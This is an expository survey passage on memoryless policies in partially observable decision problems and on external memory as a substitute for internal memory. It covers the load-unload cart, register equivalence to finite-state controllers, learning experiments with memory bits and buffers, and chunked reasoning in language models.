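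Tracking the belief can take little memory. In the example, the agent only needs to remember whether its last action was a fetch, or just whether the step number is odd or even. In general, it takes a lot of memory, because a world with 20 hidden yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and the belief has a probability for each. Sinha and Mahajan add that computing a belief requires a model of the environment, which a learning agent often doesn't have.

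*MemoryArena* (2026) applies this picture to AI agents that work on related tasks over several sessions. In principle, a memory system that returned exactly what the agent needs to work out its current belief would let it act as if it saw the full state. But in the benchmark's tests, agents with leading memory and retrieval systems had low success rates, and performance fell as the tasks got deeper. *MemoryArena* attributes this decline to "belief drift", an accumulation of small errors in the agent's implicit estimate of the state. Storing a record of the past therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent has a good summary of it.

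### An unknown environment is a hidden state

An agent that can see everything around it may still not know the probabilities that govern its environment. We can treat these probabilities as a hidden part of the state that never changes, which turns the problem into a POMDP.

Suppose fast fitting succeeds 80% of the time with a sound tool and 20% with a worn one. The tools look the same, and 95% of them are sound. The agent can see its hand again and starts with a part in it. Before the first attempt, it expects a fast fit to succeed with probability 0.77. If it drops the part, the probability that its tool is sound becomes

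$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.83,$$

and the expected success rate falls to 0.70. Fast fitting is worthwhile only above 0.725, so the agent should now switch to careful fitting.

Fitting fast until the first drop and carefully afterwards is the best policy when the odds are hidden, with a value of 0.924 from B, although it was a slight mistake when the odds were known. Always fitting fast has a value of 0.916, always fitting carefully 0.909, and the best random mixture of the two 0.917.

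The gain is small because the agent has only one part to fit. Memory would add nothing if sound and worn tools were equally common, because the agent should then fit carefully from the start, and no observation would change that. Memory becomes useful again if the agent keeps the same tool for a long series of parts. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a new errand after every success, always fitting carefully is worth 25.25. An agent that fits fast until its drops outnumber its successes, and carefully from then on, earns 25.48. An agent told at the start which kind of tool it had would expect 26.14.

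Researchers call the enlarged model a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Each of its states pairs an ordinary state with a probability distribution over the possible environments. An optimal policy for it balances trying things out against using what the agent already knows, because the expected later rewards include the benefit of what the agent learns.

The same reasoning applies to agents that have finished training. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) show that when an agent trains on a limited number of conditions and then faces new ones, even a fully observed MDP in effect becomes a POMDP. The agent's experience is consistent with several environments, and its current observation may not show which one it is in. They call this the epistemic POMDP. Their approximate solution, which uses an ensemble of models, generalised significantly better than existing methods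 on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. So even if a memoryless policy is optimal for the environment the designer imagines, the agent may still need memory, or at least some randomness, if the designer isn't sure about the environment.

### Finding the best memoryless policy

Value iteration solves finite MDPs efficiently, but no efficient method is known for finding the best memoryless policy in a POMDP, a problem Littman proved NP-hard in 1994. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that the problem remains hard when the policy can randomise. Finding the best policy with memory is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

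The root of the problem is that choices at different observations interfere with each other. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, write the value of an action $a$ after observation $o$ at time $t$ as

$$\bar{Q}_t(o,a) = \sum_s \Pr(S_t = s \mid O_t = o)\; Q_t(s,a).$$

The weights depend on the agent's actions before $t$, because those actions determine which states it could be in when it observes $o$. The values $Q_t(s,a)$ depend on its actions after $t$. In an MDP the observation identifies the state, so all the weight is on that state and a planner can improve every step of the policy at once. With aliasing, two changes that each look like an improvement can make the policy worse when combined.

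Their algorithm therefore changes the policy at one time step at a time, recalculating after each change as it sweeps forwards and backwards through the run. The expected return never falls, and the algorithm stops at a deterministic policy that no change at a single time step can improve. This may not be the best policy. Suppose an agent moves twice and can't see or remember its first move when it makes the second. It receives a reward of 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and 0 otherwise. If it starts with the policy "left, left", changing either move alone lowers its reward to 0, so the algorithm stops there. If the agent could see its first move, it would learn to go right after a first move right, and then learn that starting with right is better.

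Learning from experience has a similar weakness. A common method estimates the value of each observation from the value of the one that follows it. Singh and colleagues give an example in which one observation reliably leads to a reward of 2 and another doesn't, but both are first followed by situations that look the same. The method gives both observations the same value, while methods that look several steps ahead can give them different values. In 1998, Loch and Singh searched for the best memoryless policy using eligibility traces, which pass credit for a reward back over a series of earlier steps.

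The amount of randomness a memoryless policy needs depends on how many observations are ambiguous. Let $|U|$ be the number of observations that more than one state can produce, and $|A|$ the number of actions. A deterministic policy has one non-zero action probability for each observation. Montúfar and colleagues prove that some optimal stationary policy has at most $|U|(|A|-1)$ more non-zero probabilities than a deterministic one. No smaller bound holds in general. For example, if $n$ states look alike and each requires a different action, the agent may have to choose among all $n$ actions at random.

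Another test used a maze in which the agent sees only the walls around it. Two cells look the same, and an agent that always does the same thing in both gets stuck in a loop and never reaches the reward. The best memoryless policy there chooses between east and west at random. With two ambiguous observations and four actions, the bound is 6 free probabilities, compared with 30 for an unrestricted policy. In experiments, a restricted family of policies with 23 parameters learned better than the full family.

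### When hidden state does little harm

A memoryless agent loses nothing from aliasing if the same action is best in all the states that look alike, as with the number of dropped parts in the original fetch-and-fit. The loss depends on whether the hidden part of the state would change the agent's choice, rather than on how much of the state is hidden.

In *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022), Van Zuijlen and Antunes write that memoryless policies got a bad reputation from Littman's worst case, a maze in which the best memoryless policy is arbitrarily worse than one with memory. They argue that memoryless policies are still useful as a step towards policies with memory. The agent can plan as if it will remember nothing from now on, then use what it does remember when it plans again. They report that this method came within 20% of the optimal value in 60% of a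 large set of test problems. This is encouraging, but it doesn't directly measure how well purely memoryless agents can do, because the resulting policy uses the history.

Guarantees also exist for special classes of problems. *Stochastic Control via Entropy Compression* (2016) gives a condition under which a randomised memoryless controller reaches its target quickly even with very noisy yes-or-no observations. With other things fixed, the time it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

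An agent that doesn't keep a full belief can still keep a limited summary of its history, such as the last few observations or the internal state of a finite-state controller. Such a controller has a fixed number of memory states and updates its current one after each observation. Two memory states are enough for the example of Singh and colleagues, since the agent only has to alternate. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a proof by Yu and Bertsekas that deterministic policies with a finite history can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, though the history may have to be long.

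Sinha and Mahajan describe bounds on the loss when a summary predicts the next reward and its own next value only approximately, and the loss shrinks to zero as the prediction errors do. The losses in the two-state example are huge because the single observation there is a very poor summary. The same action earns $R$ after one history and $-R$ after another, so any one prediction must be wrong by at least $R$ in one of the two cases. Performance gets worse gradually as the agent's input becomes less accurate at predicting the reward and its own next value, but the number of states the agent confuses is not a good measure of the loss.

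A recent approach is to learn the summary along with the policy. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the agent's internal state as a memory with an adjustable update rule, and derives a way to adjust that rule and the policy together to increase reward. The agent can then learn to keep information that improves later decisions without first building an accurate model of the hidden state.

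## How can actions that write to the environment replace memory?

An agent that can't keep a summary of its past in memory can leave one in the environment and observe it later. People do this when they write a shopping list, tie a string around a finger, or put a book by the front door to remember to take it to work. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) use these examples in *Learning Policies with External Memory* to introduce a general method. In each case, a person changes what they will see later so that a memoryless policy works well.

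Actions that write to the environment can replace memory through stigmergy, a word the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959 to explain how termites coordinate their building. The result of one termite's work prompts the next piece of work, so the termites do not need a plan or a memory of what they have done.

Michael Littman brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 1993, when he discussed a hypothetical agent that could learn to control a set of external bits. A year later he searched for good policies of this kind in problems where the model was known. The method in Mario Martín's 1998 thesis needed no model, but it assumed that some deterministic policy always reaches the goal within a set number of steps, and it didn't optimize for a short route. Peshkin and colleagues wanted a method without these restrictions.

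### A cart with one bit

The main example is the load-unload problem. A cart starts empty at the Unload end of a track with five locations. It must pick up a load at the Load end and bring it back to Unload for a reward. The cart can see when it is at either end, but it can't see whether it is loaded. In the middle of the track, it should go right toward Load if it is empty and left toward Unload if it is loaded, but the two situations look the same. A memoryless cart can do no better than toss a coin at each middle location, so a round trip takes 32 moves on average instead of the minimum of 8.

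Now give the cart one bit that it can always see and change, and let it follow this rule:

- at Unload, set the bit to 1 and go right;
- at Load, clear the bit to 0 and go left;
- anywhere else, go right if the bit is 1 and left if it is 0.

| Moves so far | Location | Loaded (hidden) | Bit on arrival | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unload | no | either | set the bit, go right |
| 1 to 3 | middle | no | 1 | go right |
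| 4 | Load | yes | 1 | clear the bit, go left |
| 5 to 7 | middle | yes | 0 | go left |
| 8 | Unload | yes | 0 | none: the cart collects its reward |

Every line of the rule depends only on what the cart sees now, so the policy is memoryless, yet the cart makes the trip in 8 moves. The starting value of the bit doesn't matter because the cart's first action overwrites it.

One bit would also be enough for a track with a thousand locations. If all the middle locations look alike, a record of the last ten observations would not be enough, because the cart would soon forget which end it had come from. More generally, Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* that an agent with a fixed amount of memory can remember only a finite number of events, but those events can be arbitrarily far in the past.

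### The formal definition

*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines an external memory as a tuple $(M, W, \Gamma, \eta)$, where $M$ is a finite set of memory states and $W$ is a finite set of write actions. The distribution $\eta$ gives the probability of each starting state, and the update rule $\Gamma$ gives the probability of each next state. For the cart, $M$ and $W$ are both $\{0,1\}$, and the update rule replaces the old bit with the one the cart writes.

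Attaching such a memory to a POMDP produces what they call a memory-augmented environment. At each step:

1. the agent sees a pair $(o,m)$, the ordinary observation and the current memory state;
2. it chooses a pair $(a,w)$, an ordinary action and a write action;
3. the original environment produces a reward $r$, a new state and a new observation $o'$, exactly as it would have done without the memory;
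4. the memory moves to $m'$ with probability $\Gamma(m' \mid m, w, o, a, r, o')$.

A memoryless policy for the new environment is a rule $\pi(a,w \mid o,m)$. The best such rule is at least as good as the best memoryless policy for the original problem, because the agent can ignore the memory. *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States* (Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2015) uses the same construction for robots, with real numbers in place of bits.

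Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that adding a memory to a POMDP produces another POMDP, whose hidden state is the triple $(s,m,o)$, rather than an MDP. They illustrate why with a three-step task in which every state looks the same and the agent earns 1 only for taking actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Suppose the agent can save its latest action. When its memory contains "2", action 3 will earn the reward if the agent took action 1 and then 2, but not if it started with action 2. The memory holds only what the agent wrote, which can be the same after different pasts. The record is reliable under the optimal policy, because that policy never starts with action 2.

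### Why a visible register is as good as an internal one

A finite-state controller keeps its memory inside the agent. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) describes such a controller by a set $N$ of memory states, a starting state $n_0$ and two rules. We write $\alpha(a \mid n,o)$ for the probability of taking action $a$ in memory state $n$ after observation $o$, and $\delta(n' \mid n,o,a)$ for the probability of then moving to memory state $n'$.

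To reproduce this controller without internal memory, put a register in the environment that the agent can see and that holds one value from $N$. Start it at $n_0$, and let the agent overwrite it at each step. The agent then follows the memoryless policy

$$\pi(a, n' \mid o, n) = \alpha(a \mid n,o)\;\delta(n' \mid n,o,a).$$

It reads $n$ from the register, chooses $a$ as the controller would, and writes the value that the controller would have moved to.

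To check that the two agents behave identically, compare the probabilities of a whole run. If the environment starts in $s_0$ with probability $\mu(s_0)$, then under the controller a run of $T$ steps has probability

$$\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} q(o_t \mid s_t)\;\alpha(a_t \mid n_t,o_t)\;\delta(n_{t+1} \mid n_t,o_t,a_t)\;P_{a_t}(s_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The memoryless policy replaces the two middle factors with $\pi(a_t,n_{t+1} \mid o_t,n_t)$, which is defined as their product. The register doesn't affect the first and last factors, so every run of any length has the same probability under both agents.

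The construction also works in reverse. We can split any memoryless policy that uses the register, $\pi(a,n' \mid o,n)$, into the probability of $a$ and the probability of $n'$ given $a$, which are the two rules of a controller. A register with $|N|$ values is therefore equivalent to $|N|$ internal memory states. The register needs $\lceil \log_2 |N| \rceil$ bits, so replacing five memory states takes three bits.

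Derman and Strauch's memoryless imitator matched the agent it copied only at each time step separately, so it could fail at goals that depend on the past. An agent with a register matches the controller over whole runs, so it does equally well at any goal. For example, the errands with a budget and a deadline required the agent to keep track of 1760 combinations, but an agent with no internal memory can do them if it writes 11 bits at each step.

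Researchers use this equivalence to simplify the search for controllers. Junges and colleagues call the enlarged problem the $k$-unfolding. It contains $k$ copies of every state, one for each value of the register, and the agent's observation shows which copy it is in. According to *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), some controller with $k$ memory states meets a given specification exactly when some memoryless policy meets it in the $k$-unfolding. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) uses the same step so that its method only has to handle memoryless policies. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives a similar reduction for controllers that must also limit communication. The search remains hard because finding the best memoryless policy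 in a POMDP is NP-hard and the unfolding makes the POMDP larger.

Whether the match is exact depends on when the memory updates. In the definition above, the controller updates its memory before the next observation arrives, and the agent writes at the same point. Some definitions let the update use both the last action and the observation that follows it. A register with $|N|$ values may then be too small, because the agent must also store its last action until it sees the next observation. Junges and colleagues suggest inserting a pause after every action to give the memory time to update.

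### How much storage is enough?

An agent with enough room can write down everything it has seen and done, and then act as well as any agent with full internal memory. With discounting, it can stop after a while at little cost. If rewards are between 0 and 1, everything after the first $H$ steps is worth at most

$$\gamma^H + \gamma^{H+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that acts optimally for $H$ steps and arbitrarily afterwards therefore loses at most this much. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.1, we need $0.9^H \le 0.01$, so 44 steps are enough.

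With two actions and two observations, each step produces one of four action-observation pairs. Up to its 44th decision, the agent has completed at most 43 steps, so it has to distinguish $1 + 4 + \dots + 4^{43}$ histories, which is fewer than $4^{44} = 2^{88}$. A record of 88 bits is therefore enough. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same tolerance, the agent needs 688 steps and at most 1376 bits, or 172 bytes.

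For a given set of actions and observations, this bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden states. Finding a suitable policy is harder than storing the record, because an 88-bit record can take about $10^{26}$ different values and the agent needs a suitable response to each.

Toro Icarte and colleagues give another bound, based on belief states. Let $u$ be the largest number of different beliefs that an agent could have after histories that end in the same observation. They prove that the agent can match the best policy with full memory if it has

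$$\lceil \log_2 |O| \rceil + \lceil \log_2 |A| \rceil + \lceil \log_2 u \rceil$$

bits, where $|O|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of observations and actions. The agent uses them to store its last observation, its last action and the number of its last belief on a list. When the next observation arrives, this is exactly what it needs to work out its new belief.

Many problems need far fewer bits than the bound. If the cart can tell all five locations apart, the bound is $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$ bits, although one is enough. In the version of fetch-and-fit where the agent can't see its hand, the bound is infinite, because each further fetch produces a new belief. One bit is still enough, because the best policy alternates between two actions. The bound allows for every belief the agent could reach under any policy, but a good policy may reach only a few of them.

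For some problems, however, no finite amount of storage gives exactly optimal behaviour. One example is the earlier agent that fits a long series of parts with a tool that may be sound or worn. Its belief about the tool depends on how many more successes than drops it has had with fast fitting, and this difference has no upper limit. It should switch to careful fitting when the difference falls low enough. With finite storage, after a long enough run of successes, the agent must store two different values of the difference identically. It will then react the same way to a series of drops from either value, although it should switch sooner from the smaller one.

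This mistake can do very little harm. If the tool is sound, the chance that, counting from a given moment, drops will ever outnumber successes by ten is $4^{-10}$, about one in a million, so an agent that stops counting at 9 will very rarely be misled.

### What writing costs

Peshkin and colleagues compare two ways of adding $L$ bits to an agent, one of which adds a separate action for changing each bit. This keeps the list of actions short, but the agent can't do anything else while it writes. If the cart has to write this way and its bit starts at 0, the trip takes ten steps instead of eight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two extra steps reduce the value of the reward by 19%. Peshkin and colleagues suggest leaving write actions out of the discounting, which corrects the value but doesn't stop the world from changing while the agent writes.

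Separate write actions also require a carefully chosen code. Suppose the agent wants to change two bits from 01 to 10, one at a time. It must pass through 00 or 11, and it has no memory of being halfway through a change. It must therefore respond to the intermediate value by finishing the change, so that value can't have another meaning in the same situation.

The alternative is to pair each ordinary action with every possible content of the memory. Writing then takes no extra time, and the agent can reproduce a controller exactly, but the number of actions grows by a factor of $2^L$.

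Toro Icarte and colleagues propose a memory that avoids this growth by limiting what the agent can write. The memory is a list of $k$ past observations, and at each step the agent decides only whether to add the current one and drop the oldest. In a variant, the agent saves its action along with the observation. The table compares the three designs for an agent with two ordinary actions.

| Design | Number of actions with 10 bits of memory | Extra steps for writing |
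|---|---|---|
| a separate action to flip each bit | 12 | one per flipped bit |
| ordinary action combined with new memory content | 2048 | none |
| ordinary action combined with "save" or "don't save" | 4 | none |

An agent that can only save observations can't write itself arbitrary messages, but this has the advantage that it can't record something that never happened. In one example, an agent tries to reach a cookie above it while an invisible force pulls it down, and a button turns the force off. The agent should press the button, note that it has done so, and go to the cookie. If it has a bit of memory it can set freely, it can write "force off" without having pressed the button, and it will then head for the cookie and fail to reach it.

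### What a usable record requires

The proof of equivalence assumed an ideal register. In a real environment, a mark can replace memory only if it lasts unchanged until the agent has to decide, the agent can see it then, and the agent reads it by the same convention it used to write it.

Natural marks fail the visibility condition more often than any other. *Societal Implicit Memory and his Speed on Tracking Extrema over Dynamic Environments* points out that an insect can read another insect's mark only if it visits the place where the mark was left, or its surroundings. If the cart's bit were a flag at the Unload end, the cart couldn't see it from the middle of the track, the only place where it needs the bit. The agent must either carry its record with it or leave the record where it will make the decision.

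How long a record has to last depends on the task, and even a small error rate adds up over many steps. If each step has a 1% chance of corrupting a bit, the chance that the bit is untouched after 50 steps is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. If corruption means that the bit flips, a second flip may undo the first, so the bit is right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. Longer records are more fragile. At the same error rate, an 88-bit record has only a 41% chance of surviving a single step intact.

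Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition covers such noise, because the update rule $\Gamma$ can be random. But their guarantee of optimal behaviour holds only if two histories that end in the same observation but lead to different beliefs never produce the same record. No memory, however large, meets this condition if noise can turn any record into any other.

An agent can protect its record without remembering anything. Suppose it keeps three copies of a bit and, at each step, sets all three to the value that at least two of them show. This rule depends only on what the agent currently sees. The record becomes wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same step, which has a probability of about 0.0003. The chance of avoiding such an error for 50 steps is 98.5%, compared with 61% for a single untouched copy.

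Noise also does little harm when the agent can relearn what it wrote down. Suppose the cart's bit has a 1% chance of flipping after each move. A flip sends the cart back the way it came, but when it reaches the end of the track, it writes the correct value again and turns around. The trip takes 8.24 moves on average, compared with 8 without noise. An agent that wrote down an instruction it heard only once can't relearn it after a flip.

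The convention for reading a mark is arbitrary, but it has to stay the same. The cart could use 0 for "go right" and 1 for "go left" instead. If someone changed only the reading half of the rule, the cart would set the bit to 1 at Unload, go right, read 1 as "go left", and shuttle between the first two locations forever. An agent that learns a new policy while its old marks are still in place can misread them in the same way.

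### Writing with ordinary actions

An agent doesn't need a special write action if its ordinary actions leave visible traces. In the example with two doors, the agent had to look into both rooms and couldn't remember which one it had seen. If it leaves each door open behind it, it can follow the memoryless rule "take a closed door", and the open doors replace the flags.

The cart can also manage without a bit of memory if it leaves a trail and can see the locations next to it. Suppose each mark fades after one or two steps. The fresh mark is then to the cart's left on the way out and to its right on the way back, so the rule "turn round at the ends, and otherwise move away from the fresh mark" takes it to Load and back. A permanent trail would stop working for this task once the cart had marked the whole track, because its surroundings would then look the same in both directions.

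Martin and colleagues study traces of this kind. In one of their environments, a path appears wherever the agent has been and then gradually fades, although leaving a path is not part of the agent's goal. They contrast their approach with that of Peshkin and colleagues, whose agents can change explicit memory bits.

They also prove that if a history contains an artifact, such as the folded corner that shows a page was once flat, some sequence with one fewer observation gives just as much information about what the agent will see next. The agent doesn't have to store the earlier observation, because it can infer it from the artifact.

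An artifact has to be certain proof, a high standard for real-world traces. Footprints in the snow show where the agent has been only if nobody else has walked there. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a more general theory would allow for traces that give only partial information. They also note that the paths in their experiments don't show which way the agent was going.

Martin and colleagues argue that these traces count as memory under criteria that philosophers have used for external memory in living things, such as the trails of slime moulds. A memory should help with decisions, it should be open to change, and some process should select what is relevant. But the agents also benefit from paths they can't change. The researchers take this as a sign that the criteria may need refining, and that reading matters more than writing for learning to navigate.

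### The worker who forgets everything

Alan Turing used the same idea in his 1936 analysis of computation. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints part of this analysis. Turing's "computer" is a person who calculates with pencil and paper. The person's "state of mind" and the symbols they are looking at determine what they do next. Turing assumes there are finitely many states of mind. He says this isn't a serious restriction, because the person can avoid a more complicated state of mind by writing more symbols.

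In a Turing machine, a finite control replaces the states of mind, and a tape replaces the paper. The control is like a finite-state controller, and the tape is like an external memory that never runs out. Emil Post independently described a very similar system in the same year. His worker moves along a row of boxes, marking or erasing them according to a fixed, numbered list of directions. The worker still has to remember the number of the current direction.

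Turing also showed how to do without this last piece of internal memory. He imagines a worker who may stop at any time, go away and forget the calculation. Before leaving, the worker writes a note with instructions for continuing. In the extreme case, the worker does only one step at each sitting, so each note must contain instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape then together determine the state of the calculation.

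A worker who remembers nothing between sittings and relies on a written note to continue follows a memoryless policy. The note serves as the memory register, so the worker must be able to see it at every sitting, whichever part of the tape they are working on. With unlimited tape, an agent that remembers nothing between steps can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. With limited tape, it can do whatever a finite-state controller of the corresponding size can.

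## Do learning agents find and use external memory in practice?

A register that the agent can see is as good as internal memory if the agent knows what to write in it and how to respond to what it reads. A learning agent starts out knowing neither. Making a record helps only if the agent later responds to it correctly, and the agent can't learn the correct response until it makes the record consistently. Researchers have tried to solve this problem since the 1990s, with mixed success.

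### Learning to use one bit

Peshkin and colleagues gave the cart in the load-unload problem a visible bit and let it learn by trial and error. The cart had separate actions for setting and clearing the bit, so each change took a step. They compared two learning algorithms. SARSA(1) keeps an estimate of how well each action works after each observation. At the end of a trial, it moves the estimate for every action the cart took towards the reward that followed. VAPS(1), which they simplified from a method by Baird and Moore, directly adjusts the probabilities of the actions to raise the expected reward.

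The researchers gave each algorithm 50 runs of 1,000 trials, and the cart started each run with no knowledge of the task. They stopped and penalised any trial that took four times as long as the best possible trip. On a track with five locations, the two algorithms did about equally well. Most runs settled on the optimal trip of nine steps, though occasionally a run reached nine and then got worse. The nine steps are eight moves and one change of the bit, which is enough if the cart treats the bit's starting value as "go right".

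The results differed when the researchers added a second loading site and punished the cart for taking a load from the wrong one. VAPS(1) consistently came close to the optimal policy, but SARSA(1) did not. Even a cart with a good policy sometimes picks up the wrong load, because it has to try unlikely actions in order to learn. SARSA(1) then lowers its estimates for all the actions in that trial, including the good ones. VAPS(1) adjusts each action in proportion to

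$$N_{o,a} - N_o\,\pi(a\mid o),$$

where $N_o$ is the number of times the cart saw observation $o$ during the trial and $N_{o,a}$ is the number of those times it took action $a$. This is the gap between how often the cart took the action and how often we would expect it to, given its policy. If the cart sees an observation once and takes an action that had a probability of 5%, the gap is 0.95. For an action with a probability of 95%, it is 0.05. The unlikely mistake therefore gets 19 times as much of the blame as a routine action.

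Peshkin and colleagues designed the task with two sites hoping to show such a difference, so it provides little evidence about which algorithm is better in general. Both algorithms worked best with settings that used the outcome of a whole trial rather than the estimated value of the next situation. The tasks were tiny, and one bit of memory was always enough. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, the method did not scale to more complex environments, and few researchers pursued it afterwards.

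### A teacher that fills in the memory

Zhang and colleagues replaced the bit with real numbers, seven for a simulated robot arm and four for a simpler navigation task. A neural network controlled both the movements and the memory. Such a network is hard to train with reward alone, because the reward depends on how well the whole task went and doesn't indicate what to store.

They therefore used guided policy search, in which simpler controllers act as teachers. Each teacher has to solve the task from only one starting condition, and during training it can use the full state, including the parts hidden from the network. It works out the movements and the memory contents together, and the network learns to reproduce both from its observations. A penalty keeps the teachers close to what the network does, which leads them to memory contents that help the network act correctly later.

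In one test, the arm had to put a peg into one of two holes. The network received the position of the correct hole only on the first step, and the arm could not move until the second. Like the gate in the earlier corridor example, this delay prevented the arm from recording the instruction by starting to move. The network with memory learned to use both holes, while a network without memory always went for the same one. An LSTM, a widely used type of neural network that carries an internal memory from step to step, moved the peg to a point between the holes.

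To see how much the teachers mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with the same memory using reward-weighted regression, which has no teachers. This method found no effective policy for the arm. In the navigation task, where the agent had to travel to a target and then return to its starting point, it succeeded from one of four starting points, while guided policy search succeeded from all four. The comparison is imperfect because the reported results for reward-weighted regression use a simple linear policy, which worked best for that method. All the experiments were simulations. The teachers need to see the hidden state during training, which is often possible in a laboratory but not in many other settings.

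### Why freely writable bits are hard to learn

Toro Icarte and colleagues investigated why agents without a teacher use memory bits so badly. One of their tests was the earlier example with the cookie and the button, which they call the gravity task. While the force is on, an attempt to move up takes the agent down with probability 0.9. One bit is enough to record whether the force is off, but neither of the two standard learning algorithms they tested learned to use it consistently.

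The agent can make false records, which disrupts its learning. Suppose it has learned that "force off" usually leads to a quick reward. Writing those words without pressing the button then appears to move it from a poor situation to a good one, so it favours the false record. When it goes for the cookie and fails, it lowers its estimate for "force off", even for cases where the record is true.

The earlier recall task, in which the agent must take actions 1, 2 and 3 in order, gives a numerical example of the same problem. Suppose the agent has found the optimal policy and $\gamma = 0.9$. Many algorithms estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next situation. When the memory contains "2", the agent takes action 3 next and receives a reward of 1, so the estimated value of this situation is 1.

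| First action | One-step estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the correct start | $0.9^2 = 0.81$ | 0.81 |
| 2, which skips a step | $0.9 \times 1 = 0.90$ | 0 |

The agent concludes that it should start with action 2, which leads to the record "2" one step sooner. But the record is then misleading, and the agent earns nothing. In the experiment, an agent that learned this way kept switching between the optimal policy and one that earned no reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such false improvements non-Markovian shortcuts. The agent can avoid many of them by collecting more real rewards before it relies on an estimate. In the gravity task, an algorithm did far better when it looked 20 steps ahead than when it looked 5. This fits the earlier finding that learning from whole-trial outcomes worked best for the cart.

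Perfect estimates don't remove the difficulty entirely. In a two-step version with four actions, the agent receives the following rewards.

| | Second action 0 | Second action 1 | Second action 2 | Second action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First action 0** | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **First action 1** | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| **First action 2** | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| **First action 3** | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 |
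| **Average** | −1.25 | 0.5 | −2.375 | 0.5625 |

The best plan is 0 and then 2, which earns a reward of 1. An agent that begins by acting and writing at random can't tell from its record which action it took first, so it can judge the second action only by the averages in the bottom row. By those averages, action 2 looks worst and action 3 looks best. Action 1 looks like the best first action, because nothing very bad can follow it. The agent therefore comes to choose 1 and then 3, which earns 0.75. Once it has settled on that plan, it no longer has a reason to record whether it started with 0.

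Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that an idealised learner, which improves its policy in small steps using exact values, gets stuck in this way no matter how many bits of memory it has. The proof assumes a particular rule for breaking ties between equally good things to write. Two bits are enough to represent the best policy, so the learner fails because of how it learns, not because its memory is too small. We can make the loss as large as we like by scaling up the rewards.

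### Buffers that hold only real observations

Their remedy is the restricted memory described earlier, a buffer to which the agent can add only its current observation. In the gravity task, a one-observation buffer worked better than either a free bit or a memory that always keeps the previous observation. In the two-step task above, a buffer that saves one observation and the action led to the best plan, while five free bits did not. But in another variant of the recall task, a one-entry buffer led to a suboptimal policy, though a larger one solved the problem.

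The main experiments trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared these buffers with other memories and with LSTMs, over 30 runs for each. In one task, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. It repeatedly passes through a hallway where all observations look much the same, so a record of the last few soon becomes useless. In another hallway task, the agent needs keys from different rooms to open two doors. Agents with six-entry buffers solved both tasks, while the LSTM agents did no better than chance.

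In two further tasks, set in a small grid world, the agent had to open two doors in the right order or find an object matching one it had seen earlier. Agents with three-entry buffers consistently found good policies, while about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor ones.

The buffers gave no clear advantage in the Atari games Pong and Seaquest. The agent saw one frame at a time, so it couldn't tell which way things were moving, but little else was hidden. A memory that keeps the last three frames supplies the missing information. In Pong, the buffer of chosen observations performed about as well as this simpler memory, and in Seaquest it did better than the LSTM. The version that also saves actions did badly in both games with PPO and took longer to train than the LSTM, though the buffers were faster to train in most other cases.

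An LSTM can store the facts needed for the hallway tasks, so these results show only how hard it was to train one with this algorithm, even after the researchers had adjusted its settings. The tasks also suited the buffers, because a few past observations contained everything the agent needed. A running total is easy to write in bits but would be less convenient to keep in a buffer of observations.

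### Language models that continue from their own text

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, choosing each one based on the text in its context window. Models trained for reasoning write out long workings before they answer. This process has the Markov property if we treat the question and all the text so far as the state, but only because that state contains the whole history. The state also keeps growing, and with the usual attention mechanism, ten times as much reasoning requires about a hundred times as much computation.

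Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, put a limit on the state. Their method, Delethink, divides the reasoning into chunks and clears the context after each one. If $q$ is the question and $y_{l-1}$ is the text of the previous chunk, the model starts chunk $l$ from

$$x_l = q \oplus (\text{the last } m \text{ tokens of } y_{l-1}),$$

where $\oplus$ means that one text follows the other. The end of each chunk therefore serves as the register, and the model learns through reinforcement learning to leave there whatever it needs to continue. In the main experiments, a chunk had room for about 8,000 tokens and the model kept the last 4,000. The first chunk then provides 8,000 tokens of reasoning and each later one adds 4,000, so a model can think for 24,000 tokens in five chunks.

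The researchers trained a Delethink model with 1.5 billion parameters and compared it with a model trained to use all 24,000 tokens at once. Even without full context, the Delethink model did as well or better on mathematics competition problems. It also matched or slightly outperformed the full-context model on science questions and programming tasks, which were not part of the training. When both models were allowed to reason for longer than in training, the Delethink model kept improving while the full-context model levelled off.

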